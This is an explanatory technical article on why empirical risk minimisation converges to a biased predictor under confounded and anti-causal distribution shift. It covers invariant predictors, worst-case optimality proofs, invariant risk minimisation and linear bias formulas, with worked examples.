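# Why empirical risk minimisation is asymptotically biased under confounding and anti-causal shift, and what that means for out-of-distribution prediction

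## What are empirical risk minimisation, structural equations and distribution shift?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model. It chooses, from a set of candidate models, the one with the lowest average error on the training data. Least-squares regression and most training of neural network classifiers are examples. ERM does well when new cases come from the same source as the training data, but it can do badly when they come from another hospital, region or year. One reason is that some features correlate with the target only because a hidden common cause affects both, while others are effects of the target. If the strength of these links differs between sources, ERM converges, even with unlimited data, to a different predictor from the one that stays valid across all sources. The gap between the two predictors is ERM's asymptotic bias.

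### Risk, and what learning theory guarantees

Write X for the features of a case, Y for the target, and f for a predictor, a function that turns X into a guess at Y. A loss function ℓ scores each guess; in regression it is usually the squared error, (Y − f(X))². The risk of f is its expected loss over the whole distribution that generates the data:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The risk can't be computed because nobody knows the whole distribution. The empirical risk replaces the expectation with an average over the training examples, and ERM picks the function f with the smallest empirical risk from a chosen class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) credits the rule to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who made it his first "inductive principle".

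A low average on the sample need not mean a low risk. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats it as the only remaining worry once optimisation has driven the empirical risk down. Learning theory supplies bounds on it. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, restate a standard one for a finite class of |H| candidate models whose loss never exceeds L in absolute value. Given more than

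(8L²/ν²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

examples, ERM's choice has a risk within ν of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. With L = 1, a thousand candidates, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 8,500 examples. Tightening ν to 0.01 multiplies the figure by a hundred. So with enough data ERM gets as close as one likes to the best model in the class.

Best for which distribution, though? An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a region or a year, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. Write R^e(f) for the risk in environment e. If a share π^e of the training examples comes from environment e, then the risk in the guarantee is the pooled one:

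R(f) = Σ π^e R^e(f)

If a team takes 70% of its records from one hospital and 30% from another, it gets a guarantee only for that 70:30 mixture. The guarantee doesn't cover a third hospital or, strictly speaking, either of the original two alone.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk is the expected loss in an environment not seen in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) bounds the error in a new domain by the error in the old one plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that, without any assumption about that difference, performance after deployment "can be arbitrarily poor".

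This is easy to miss in practice because researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting off a test set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Shuffling makes the guarantee apply to the test set, but it also discards the record of what varied between writers.

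### Structural equations and three graphs

A joint distribution does not show why two variables are correlated. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks and human births. The number of storks may help to predict the birth rate, but a politician should not expect to raise the birth rate by bringing in more storks. To predict the effect of a change, we need to know which variable depends on which.

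A structural equation model gives each variable an equation that expresses it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, write the general form as X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i and U_i for its noise, which is independent of the other noise terms. The := sign denotes assignment, so the equation can't be rearranged like an ordinary equality. If X1 is a cause of Y, forcing X1 to a new value changes Y, but forcing Y to a new value leaves X1 unchanged. Moving from one environment to another changes one or more of the equations or noise distributions and leaves the rest as they were.

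The argument about ERM needs only three observed variables: a cause X1, the target Y and a second feature X2. In the simplest linear case Y follows

Y ← γX1 + ε

where ε has mean zero and is independent of X1. The number γ is the structural coefficient, the amount by which Y rises when someone sets X1 one unit higher. It need not equal the coefficient of X1 in a regression, which is whatever number minimises squared error given the other features in that regression. Ahuja and colleagues hold this equation fixed in every environment and compare three graphs, which differ in where X2 comes from.

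In the *unrelated* graph, an arrow runs from X1 to Y, and X2 has no path to either. X2 can vary by any amount between environments without carrying any information about Y.

In the *confounded* graph X1 still points to Y, but ε now points to both Y and X2:

X2 ← ε + N

with N a separate noise term. A confounder is an unobserved common cause of the target and a feature, and here ε plays that part. (A fuller version has a hidden variable H that feeds both ε and X2.) Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, offer an example from product reviews. Suppose that people who engage with book reviews are more upbeat than people who engage with reviews of electronics, and that upbeat people more readily vote a review "helpful". A cheerful tone will then correlate with helpfulness although neither causes the other, and the correlation will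 differ between books and electronics.

In the *anti-causal* graph the arrows run X1 → Y → X2:

X2 ← Y + N

An anti-causal feature is an effect of the target. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, the target, and lung cancer causes weight loss. If a health service widens its screening, doctors diagnose some patients earlier, when they are less ill, so the typical weight loss among diagnosed patients changes.

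A feature such as X2 is called spurious when its association with the target changes between environments. The term can be misleading in the anti-causal case, where the feature is an effect of the target. Weight loss, for example, is a real symptom that a doctor should not ignore, but it is spurious in the technical sense because its association with the disease differs between clinics.

The usual example is a cow on a pasture, where X1 is the shape of the animal and X2 the background. A classifier that relies on green fields will miss a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, which recognised the animal on an Alpine pasture but not by the sea. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the camels that often accompany the example, as part of a "thought experiment". Ahuja and colleagues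 mistakenly credit Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell cows from camels. The classifier that Beery and colleagues trained used wildlife-camera images from ten locations. It misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region.

### Kinds of distribution shift

One can factor a joint distribution as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the common names for shifts follow from these factorisations. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Label shift is a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. A change in P(Y|X) itself is often called concept shift, and it is the hard case because the mapping the model has fitted is no longer the right one. Reweighting the data or aligning the features can often partly correct for covariate shift and label shift, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical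 Image Analysis* (2026), because some component of the distribution is unchanged.

The graph and the equation that differs between environments matter more than these names, which do not correspond one to one with the three graphs.

| What differs between environments | Unrelated graph | Confounded graph | Anti-causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of X1 | Covariate shift | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
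| Equation or noise of X2 | Covariate shift | P(Y\|X) changes | P(Y\|X) changes |
| Variance of ε | P(Y\|X) changes in spread, but its mean stays γX1 | P(Y\|X) changes, mean included | P(Y\|X) changes, mean included |
| The coefficient γ | P(Y\|X) changes | P(Y\|X) changes | P(Y\|X) changes |

The anti-causal column follows from Bayes' rule. For given features, P(Y|X1, X2) is proportional to P(Y|X1) · P(X2|Y), so it changes with how Y produces X2 but not with the distribution of X1. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) likewise states that when the inputs include both cause and effect features, covariate shift holds only if the environment has no direct influence on the effect feature. In the confounded graph, X2 provides information about ε. How much it provides depends on the noise in X2, so P(Y|X) changes with that noise.

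The last row of the table is outside the scope of the theory. If γ itself changes, the causal relation has changed too, and no choice of features from the old environments will recover it. Authors differ on the variance row. Ahuja and colleagues assume that ε has the same variance in every environment, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues let it vary within a finite range.

Label shift is absent from the table because X includes a cause of Y in all three graphs. If Y becomes more common because the distribution of X1 has changed, P(X1|Y) changes as well. Pure label shift arises when every feature is an effect of the target, a setting that *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes as Y := N_Y, X_E := f_E(Y, N_E). That is why, as *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) notes, people commonly associate label shift with anti-causal problems. It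 can also arise in any graph if whoever collects the data selects cases by their Y. Label shift changes P(Y|X) too. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without. If one patient in ten has the disease, half of the positives are true. If one in a hundred has it, only about 8% are, even though the test's error rates are the same.

Deciding whether X causes Y or Y causes X requires knowledge of how the data were generated. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the picture before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anti-causal. The edit might well change a dermatologist's diagnosis by eye, so predicting that diagnosis is causal. Statistics alone will not establish the causal direction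 or explain why P(Y|X) has changed. The change can come from a new causal mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder or biased selection of cases, and Butler and colleagues stress that all of these can produce the same pattern in the data but call for different remedies.

### What "asymptotic bias" means

"Biased even with infinite data" sounds like a contradiction of the guarantee above. It is not, because the two statements have different targets. Let f_n be the predictor that ERM returns from n examples, f_pool the one with the lowest risk on the pooled training distribution, and f_inv the invariant predictor, which is E[Y | Φ*(X)], where Φ* extracts the part of X whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. With γ fixed, that part is X1 in the confounded and anti-causal graphs, so f_inv is simply γX1. Then

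f_n − f_inv = (f_n − f_pool) + (f_pool − f_inv)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This is what statisticians mean when they call ERM consistent. The second bracket is the asymptotic bias, which does not depend on n. In the unrelated graph it is zero, because γX1 is also the best predictor for the pool. For the confounded and anti-causal graphs, Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear models it is non-zero whenever ε is correlated with the features in at least one training environment, except in mixtures of environments where the correlations cancel.

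Overfitting is a different problem from asymptotic bias. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its particular sample, so its error is higher on new examples from the same pool. A held-out test set reveals overfitting and more data fixes it, but a test set from the same pool doesn't reveal asymptotic bias and more data from that pool doesn't remove it. On held-out data from the pool, f_pool does at least as well as f_inv, and usually better, because the link between X2 and Y holds there and helps prediction. f_pool becomes unreliable in an environment where that link is weaker or reversed.

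A second fixed gap can arise when the class of models is too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Even covariate shift can then make predictions worse, because the best straight line depends on where along the curve the data lie. The result that ERM is safe under covariate shift therefore depends on conditions. Ahuja and colleagues require the true conditional mean to be in the class and the features to cover the same range of values in every environment.

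If a hidden variable affects both X1 and Y, even the regression of Y on X1 alone can change between environments, so there may be no invariant predictor to use as a benchmark. In that case, the benchmark is the structural coefficient γ, and the asymptotic bias is the distance between γ and the coefficient to which ERM converges.

Asymptotic bias is a distance between two functions or two numbers, not bias in the social sense of treating a group of people unfairly. It can lead to unfair treatment, for instance when the environments are groups of patients and the model fails for one of them, but it also occurs in data about wildlife or machine parts.

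## Which predictor works best across unseen environments?

The asymptotic bias of ERM is measured from the invariant predictor, so it matters only if the invariant predictor is a good target. The usual argument that it is concerns the worst case. Someone who plans to use a model in unsampled hospitals, and doesn't know how common each kind will be, may want the model whose error in its worst hospital is lowest. Under certain conditions, that model is the invariant predictor. The proof is short, but the conditions are strong, and another predictor can do better when they fail.

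### The worst-case objective and two conditions

Let E_all be the set of all environments in which the model may have to work, including the training environments. Ahuja and colleagues write the problem as

min over f of max over e in E_all of R^e(f)

Predictors can be compared by their highest risk in any environment, and the best predictor is the one for which this is lowest. Suppose predictor A has a risk of 1 in each of three hospitals, while predictor B has a risk of 0.5 in two of them and 1.5 in the third. B has the lower average risk, but A is chosen because its highest risk is 1 rather than 1.5.

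The answer depends on what E_all contains. If it contained every possible distribution, some environment would reverse any relation a model had learned. Ahuja and colleagues therefore impose an invariance condition. There must be a function Φ* that turns the features X into a representation Z = Φ*(X) such that, in every environment and for every value z,

E^e[Y | Z = z] = m(z) and Var^e[Y | Z = z] = ξ²

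The function m and the number ξ² have no index e because they are the same in every environment. The invariant predictor is f_inv(x) = m(Φ*(x)). In the confounded and anti-causal graphs, f_inv is again γX1, and ξ² is the variance of ε. Under covariate shift, Φ* can leave X unchanged. Only the mean and variance of Y given Z have to agree between environments. Ahuja and colleagues note that Koyama and Yamaguchi had proved a similar result that covers more loss functions but requires the whole conditional distribution to agree.

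They also assume that E_all contains at least one environment, call it q, in which X carries no information about Y beyond what Z carries. For the cow photographs, q could be a collection in which someone had pasted the animals onto backgrounds at random. q only has to be among the environments where the model might be used, and nobody needs data from it.

### Why the invariant predictor is optimal

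With squared error, these two conditions make the invariant predictor a solution of the worst-case problem. This is Proposition 1 of Ahuja and colleagues.

Start with the risk of the invariant predictor in any environment e. Its error is Y − m(Z), and m(Z) is the mean of Y given Z, so the expected squared error is the conditional variance:

R^e(f_inv) = E^e[(Y − m(Z))²] = E^e[Var^e(Y | Z)] = ξ²

The risk is ξ² in every environment, so the worst-case risk is ξ² as well.

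Now take an arbitrary predictor f and compute its risk in q. Adding and subtracting m(Z) inside the square gives

R^q(f) = E^q[(Y − m(Z))²] + E^q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] + 2E^q[(Y − m(Z))(m(Z) − f(X))]

The first term is ξ² again. The last term is zero. Given X, the factor m(Z) − f(X) is a constant, and Y − m(Z) averages to zero because in q the mean of Y given all the features is m(Z). That leaves

R^q(f) = ξ² + E^q[(m(Z) − f(X))²] ≥ ξ²

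The worst-case risk of any predictor f over all environments is at least its risk in q, which is at least ξ². The invariant predictor's worst-case risk is exactly ξ², so no predictor has a lower one. Another predictor can match it only if the two make the same predictions in q with probability one.

The result is silent about averages. A predictor that uses X2 may have a lower risk than f_inv in every environment except q.

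### The version for classification

A classifier outputs a probability f(X) that Y = 1, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. The condition on the variance is restrictive here, because a binary variable that equals 1 with probability m(z) has variance m(z)(1 − m(z)), which is the same for all z only if m(z) takes no values other than some p and 1 − p.

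For cross-entropy Ahuja and colleagues drop that condition and split the risk in a different way:

R^e(f) = E^e[H(P(Y|X))] + E^e[KL(P(Y|X) ‖ f(X))]

H is the entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains given the features. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. The average entropy of Y given Z may now differ between environments, as long as it is never higher than in q. The rest of the proof is the same as before. The invariant predictor's risk in each environment is the average entropy there, so q is its worst case, and no other predictor has lower risk in q.

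This condition restricts the mix of cases as well as the mechanism. Suppose Φ* sorts patients into a group with a 50% chance of disease (entropy 0.69) and a group with a 90% chance (entropy 0.33). A hospital that sees mostly the first group then has a higher average entropy than one that sees mostly the second, even though P(Y|Z) is the same in both. If X2 is uninformative only in the second hospital, the proof fails.

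### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose first that E_all contains no environment like q. In the confounded graph, where X2 ← ε + N, let ε have variance 1 and let N have variance 1 in some environments and 3 in the rest. The invariant predictor γX1 has a risk of 1 in every environment. The predictor γX1 + X2/4 has error (3/4)ε − N/4, so its risk is 0.625 where N has variance 1 and 0.75 where N has variance 3. This is lower than the invariant predictor's risk in every environment, so its worst-case risk is lower too.

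The same example shows why minimising the highest risk over the training environments is not enough. If X2 helps in all of them, the solution will use X2. If we then add an environment in which X2 is pure noise with variance 4, the predictor γX1 + X2/4 has a risk of 1.25 there, and the invariant predictor is optimal again.

An exact q is sufficient but not necessary. If all the noise is Gaussian and the variance v of N can grow without limit, the lowest achievable risk in an environment is v/(1 + v), which approaches 1 as v grows, so no predictor has a worst-case risk below 1. Two environments that carry opposite information can also replace q. Let N have variance 1, with X2 ← ε + N in one environment and X2 ← −ε + N in the other, and let X1 have the same distribution in both. In an equal mixture of the two, knowing X2 doesn't change the mean of Y, so any predictor's average risk over the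 pair is at least 1, and so is its worst-case risk.

The case for the invariant predictor therefore depends on whether something close to q, or a reversal, can occur. It easily can with backgrounds in photographs. It is much less plausible with lung cancer and weight loss, because a clinic where the disease had no effect on weight would be very unusual. If the environments include only realistic clinics, the predictor with the best worst-case performance will probably make some use of weight loss.

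Unequal noise is a separate problem. Consider two hospitals:

- In the quiet hospital, ε has variance 1 and X2 is unrelated noise with variance 4.
- In the noisy hospital, ε has variance 4 and X2 ← ε + N, where N also has variance 4.

The invariant predictor has risks of 1 and 4 in the two environments. The predictor γX1 + X2/2 has a risk of 2 in both, so its worst-case risk is half as large. An environment like q exists here, but the invariant predictor does worst in the noisy hospital, where X2 is useful. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the invariant predictor can still be worst-case optimal when noise levels differ, as long as q is the noisiest environment. Noise varies in the setting of Arjovsky and colleagues, so some condition like this is needed there to guarantee worst-case optimality.

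If the conditional mean changes, the proof fails at its first step. In an environment where the coefficient is γ′ instead of γ, the predictor γX1 has risk σ² + (γ′ − γ)²E[X1²], where σ² is the variance of ε. This risk can be arbitrarily large unless the change in γ and the size of X1 are bounded.

### A larger set of environments

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid both the missing q and the unequal noise by enlarging the set. Their E_all contains every joint distribution with the same conditional distribution of Y given X1. X1 can have any distribution, and X2 can depend on X1 and Y in any way.

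Assuming q is unnecessary, because one can be constructed for each environment. Take any environment a, keep its joint distribution of X1 and Y, and draw X2 independently of both. The resulting environment b also belongs to the set. The invariant predictor ignores X2, so it has the same risk in b as in a. No predictor has a lower risk in b, so every other predictor's worst-case risk is at least the invariant predictor's risk in a. This holds for every a, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the invariant predictor. Noise levels don't affect the argument, because a and b have the same noise.

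Toyota and Fukumizu then ask when invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks a representation that supports one optimal predictor in all training environments at once, has this predictor as its solution. They define an invariant representation as one for which the distribution of Y given the representation is the same across environments. For squared error they prove that an exact solution of the IRM problem is worst-case optimal if

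- every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments;
- the training environments together cover all values of X1;
- the representation has at least as many dimensions as X1;
- Y given X1 has a continuous density.

For classification, the last condition becomes a requirement that at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

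The central step of their proof is that a continuous representation can be invariant across the whole set only if it depends on X1 alone. Suppose a representation had different outputs for two values of X2, a and b, at the same X1. The set contains an environment where X2 equals a when Y falls in some interval and b otherwise, and another where a and b are swapped. The output for a would then imply that Y is inside the interval in the first environment and outside it in the second, so the representation would not be invariant.

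Of the four conditions, the one about training environments is the hardest to satisfy. With only two or three hospitals, a spurious feature may happen to have the same relation to Y in all of them. Researchers have found sufficient conditions only for simple linear structural equation models, and Toyota and Fukumizu describe the general case as unsolved for every method based on invariance. They also cite Kamath and colleagues (2021), who constructed distributions for which the exact IRM solution is not worst-case optimal. So Proposition 1 justifies the target but does not guarantee that training data will identify it.

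### From finding causes to making predictions

The idea of invariance across environments came from work on finding causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) noted that a causal model generally predicts as well after an intervention on the predictor variables as before it, whereas a non-causal model's predictions can go badly wrong. To find the causal model, they collected all the models whose accuracy is invariant across experimental settings. With high probability, this set includes the causal model.

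*Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) describes the resulting procedure, invariant causal prediction. The method regresses Y on each subset of the features and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. It then lists the features that appear in every subset that passes. If the environments don't act on Y directly and the tests are run at the 5% level, the list has at least a 95% probability of containing only causes of Y.

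The list can be too short. If environments in the anti-causal graph X1 → Y → X2 differ only in how Y produces X2, the subset {X1} passes, but so does the empty subset, because the distribution of Y is the same in every environment. These subsets share no features, so the list is empty. It would contain X1 if the distribution of X1 also differed between environments.

An empty list is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid naming a false cause, but it does not help with prediction. In this example, the constant predictor and γX1 are both invariant, but the constant's risk is higher by γ² times the variance of X1, so invariance alone does not identify the useful representation. The existence of q rules out the constant, because a constant representation would need an environment in which no feature, including X1, was informative about Y.

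Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2015) made prediction the goal in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They assume that, for some subset S* of the features, the distribution of Y given X_S* is the same in every task. They prove that, among continuous functions, E[Y | X_S*] has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution and meet a technical condition on their densities. The theorem doesn't require S* to consist of the causes of Y. Toyota and Fukumizu took their set of environments from this work.

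### Three functions that need not be the same

Discussions of "the causal predictor" often run together three different functions:

- the invariant conditional expectation, E[Y | Φ*(X)], which depends on which environments are in the set;
- the regression on the causes, which is the mean of Y given the observed causes of Y;
- the structural function, which gives the mean response of Y when someone intervenes to set the causes to chosen values.

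In the confounded and anti-causal graphs, all three equal γX1, because ε is independent of X1.

When Y has a stable effect, the invariant conditional expectation differs from the regression on the causes. This effect could be a feature X3 ← Y + N3 whose equation is the same in every environment, such as a laboratory test that works identically in every hospital. If ε and N3 are Gaussian with variance 1, the mean of Y given X1 and X3 is (γX1 + X3)/2. This predictor is as invariant as γX1, but its risk is 0.5 instead of 1. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which, if interventions affect only certain variables, there is a largest set of features for which the conditional expectation of Y carries over to a new environment.

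Even if X3's own equation is stable, its relation to Y can change. If Y affected X3 only through X2, any change in how Y produces X2 would alter that relation. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) examines environments where the mechanisms of Y and the stable features stay fixed while those of the other, changeable features vary. Using all the stable features is not always best in this setting. The earlier optimality results define stability by an ordinary conditional distribution, which makes it possible to construct an environment where any other subset does worse. The 2021 paper instead uses the distribution of Y after an intervention on the changeable features, and proves that the full stable set is optimal when that distribution reduces to an ordinary conditional one.

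When X1 and Y share a hidden cause, the regression of Y on its observed causes differs from the structural function. Thams gives an example that fits medical treatment. A patient's hidden fitness H is Gaussian with variance 1, and fitter patients are more likely to receive a treatment T, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−H)). The outcome is Y ← θT + H + ε, where ε also has variance 1. Average H is about 0.4 in treated patients and −0.4 in untreated patients. The groups' mean outcomes therefore differ by about θ + 0.8, although the treatment itself raises the outcome by only θ.

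| Setting | Invariant conditional expectation | Regression on observed causes | Structural function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded or anti-causal graph | γX1 | γX1 | γX1 |
| The same, plus a stable effect X3 | (γX1 + X3)/2 | γX1 | γX1 |
| Hidden H; doctors allocate T by the same rule everywhere | Slope of about θ + 0.8 | Slope of about θ + 0.8 | Slope of θ |
| Hidden H; the allocation rule varies | None that uses T | Changes between environments | Slope of θ |

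Which of these predictors has the lowest worst-case risk again depends on the set of environments. If all hospitals allocate treatment by the rule above, the regression is better, with a risk of about 1.8 compared with 2 for the structural function. If the set also includes a randomised trial, where T is independent of H, the structural function's risk stays at 2, because its error is H + ε however doctors allocate treatment. In the trial, the old regression has a risk of about 2.2, and no predictor based on T can have a risk below 2. As in Proposition 1, the structural function is now optimal because its risk is the same in every environment and is the lowest achievable in one of them, the trial.

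*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves in general that the structural function is worst-case optimal if the possible interventions include at least one that removes the confounding. In linear models, the structural function is also worst-case optimal, and uniquely so, if the interventions can make X vary without limit in every direction. If neither condition holds, the best worst-case predictor may differ from the structural function, but only by a bounded amount.

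## What does ERM converge to, and when does that differ from the invariant predictor?

Under squared error, ERM converges, as the data grows, to the average of Y at each value of X in the pooled data. This average equals the invariant predictor only if the features give no information about the noise in Y, or if that information happens to cancel across environments. In linear models, a short formula gives the gap between the two and the conditions under which pooling removes it.

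### The pooled conditional mean

Write E_pool for an expectation over the pooled training distribution. Adding and subtracting E_pool[Y|X] inside the square splits the pooled risk into two parts:

R(f) = E_pool[Var_pool(Y|X)] + E_pool[(E_pool[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The first part doesn't depend on f. The second is zero when f is the pooled conditional mean, E_pool[Y|X], and positive for any function that differs from it on more than a negligible set of cases. So ERM converges to the pooled conditional mean if the model class contains it.

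Let p^e(x) be the density of the features in environment e. Then

f_pool(x) = Σ w^e(x) E^e[Y|X = x], with w^e(x) = π^e p^e(x) / Σ_o π^o p^o(x)

The weight w^e(x) is the probability that a pooled case with features x came from environment e. Suppose hospital A supplies 70% of the records and hospital B 30%, but some combination of features is four times as common in B. The weights for that combination are in the ratio 0.7 to 1.2, so B's average outcome gets 63% of the weight in the prediction. With cross-entropy loss, ERM converges to the pooled probability that Y = 1 given x, with the same weights.

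In every environment Y equals f_inv(X) + ε, where ε averages zero given Φ*(X). Substituting this into the formula for f_pool gives the asymptotic bias at x:

f_pool(x) − f_inv(x) = Σ w^e(x) E^e[ε|X = x]

The noise ε has mean zero given Φ*(X), but not necessarily given all of X. In the confounded and anti-causal graphs, X2 contains information about ε, and a model that minimises squared error will use it. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* calls this the "curse of endogeneity", because economists call features endogenous when they are related to the error. Including even one such feature can make a regression inconsistent for the invariant function.

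### A formula for linear models

Now suppose the model is linear, all variables have mean zero, and β* is the coefficient vector of the invariant predictor, so that Y = Xᵀβ* + ε. In the graphs with one cause and one spurious feature, β* = (γ, 0). Least squares picks the β at which the residuals are uncorrelated with every feature:

E_pool[X(Y − Xᵀβ)] = 0

Substituting for Y gives ρ̄ + Σ̄(β* − β) = 0, and therefore

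β_ERM = β* + Σ̄⁻¹ρ̄

Here Σ̄ = Σ π^e E^e[XXᵀ] is the pooled second-moment matrix and ρ̄ = Σ π^e ρ^e is the pooled error-feature covariance, with ρ^e = E^e[εX]. The matrix Σ̄ is invertible if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for a single environment, and the pooled version follows from the same algebra.

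With two features, write a, b and d for the pooled averages of X1², X1X2 and X2², and r for the pooled average of εX2. Since ε is independent of X1, ρ̄ is (0, r), and the formula gives

- bias in the coefficient of X2: ra / (ad − b²)
- bias in the coefficient of X1: −rb / (ad − b²)

In the confounded graph, X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, so b = 0. ERM then estimates γ correctly, and its only error is the weight it gives X2. In the anti-causal graph, X2 is correlated with X1 through Y, so ERM gets both coefficients wrong, even though X1 is unrelated to the noise. If γ and the effect of Y on X2 are both positive, the coefficient of X1 is too low.

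On the pool, the risk of β_ERM is lower than that of β* by ρ̄ᵀΣ̄⁻¹ρ̄, which is positive whenever ρ̄ is not zero.

Fan and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the distance between the pooled least-squares estimate and β* is of the same order as the length of ρ̄. They add that penalised least squares has the same problem. Penalties such as the lasso's pull coefficients towards zero, which is usually not the value of β*. If the penalty shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the estimate still converges to β_ERM.

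### Proposition 17: almost every mixture is biased

Ahuja and colleagues turn this into a general statement about training mixtures. They assume the linear model Y = γᵀZ1 + ε, where ε has mean zero, has the same variance everywhere and is independent of the causes Z1. The observed features can be a linear mixture of Z1 and a spurious part Z2, as long as some linear map recovers Z1 from them. Their Proposition 17 then reads, in the notation used here:

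*If ρ^e is nonzero in at least one training environment, linear ERM with infinite data does not converge to β*, except for a set of environment weights π that has measure zero.*

For the proof, take the gradient of the pooled risk, which is −2E_pool[X(Y − Xᵀβ)]. At β* the bracket is simply ε, so the gradient there is −2Σ π^e ρ^e. If β* minimised the risk, this gradient would be zero, and the weights would satisfy

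Σ π^e ρ^e = 0

Some ρ^e has a nonzero entry, say in position j, so row j of the condition is a linear equation in the weights with at least one nonzero coefficient. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the possible weights form a line segment if there are two environments and a triangle if there are three. The equation can't hold on this whole set, because it would then hold at each corner, where one environment has all the weight, and every coefficient would be zero. So it holds at most at one point of the segment, or at most along one line across the triangle. Weights drawn uniformly at random therefore satisfy the equation with probability zero.

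"Measure zero" is a statement about how rarely the bias is exactly zero, and the bias can still be very small. Ahuja and colleagues simulated regressions with ten features and two environments, in which the main noise terms had standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. They measured the squared distance between ERM's coefficients and the target, averaged over 25 runs:

| Simulated data | 200 examples | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
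|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Confounded | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Under covariate shift, the error roughly halves each time the sample doubles, as one would expect from sampling error alone. In the anti-causal data it levels off at about 0.75. In the confounded data it falls to 0.07, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to a very small asymptotic bias. The bias is probably small because the error-feature covariance depends on the product of the confounder's effect on Y and its effect on a feature, and they drew both effects at random around zero. The hidden variable also affected X1 in that simulation, so the target was the structural coefficient.

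### When the biases cancel

The simplest exception to Proposition 17 has two environments and one spurious feature, with ρ = +1 in one environment and ρ = −1 in the other. With equal weights, ρ̄ is zero, so linear ERM on the pooled data converges to β*, although a regression in either environment alone would be biased. If the values were +1 and −3, a 3:1 mixture would also make ρ̄ zero. In Fan and colleagues' anti-causal example, X2 equals sY plus noise, and the biases cancel in an equal mixture when the two values of s are equal in size and opposite in sign.

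Suitable weights exist only if zero is a weighted average of the vectors ρ^e. If every environment has the same nonzero ρ, every mixture has it too, and no weighting helps. Weighting also fails when there is one spurious feature and ρ varies in size but not in sign. Fan and colleagues imagine two collections of photographs in which 90% and 60% of the cows and camels stand on their usual backgrounds. Any mixture of the two has between 60% and 90% on the usual background, so the background remains informative. If a third collection has only 10% on the usual background, mixing it with the 60% collection in a ratio of 1:4 puts 50% of the animals on their usual background, and the background no longer helps to identify them. With k spurious features, the weights have to satisfy k equations, which usually takes at least k + 1 environments.

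Someone can deliberately choose weights that cancel the bias, even though the set of such weights has measure zero. A photographer can take equal numbers of pictures of each animal on each background. With an existing collection, a researcher can give more weight to the rare camels on grass, if the collection contains some and the backgrounds were recorded. Both methods require knowing which feature is spurious. Cancellation by chance is less dependable, because the weights change and the bias returns if one hospital contributes more records.

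### What carries over to flexible models

The formula β* + Σ̄⁻¹ρ̄ applies only to linear regression. Flexible models such as neural networks can use any relation between ε and the features, so they can be biased even when every feature is uncorrelated with ε. Suppose X2 ← εX1 + N. Then X2 is uncorrelated with ε, and linear ERM has no bias in any environment. But the product X1X2 is correlated with ε, so a flexible model will use it.

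Cancellation is also harder to achieve. Take two environments of equal size with Gaussian noise, where ε has variance 1 and X1 has the same distribution in both:

- In the first, X2 ← ε + N, and N has variance 1.
- In the second, X2 ← −ε + N, and N has variance 3.

The covariance between X2 and the error ε is +1 in the first environment and −1 in the second. These biases cancel on average, so linear ERM converges to γX1. They don't cancel at each value of X2, so a flexible model converges to γX1 plus a function of X2 that is about 0.17 at X2 = 1 and about −0.52 at X2 = 4. Small values of X2 are more common in the first environment, where X2 and ε tend to have the same sign, and large values are more common in the second, where they tend to have opposite signs.

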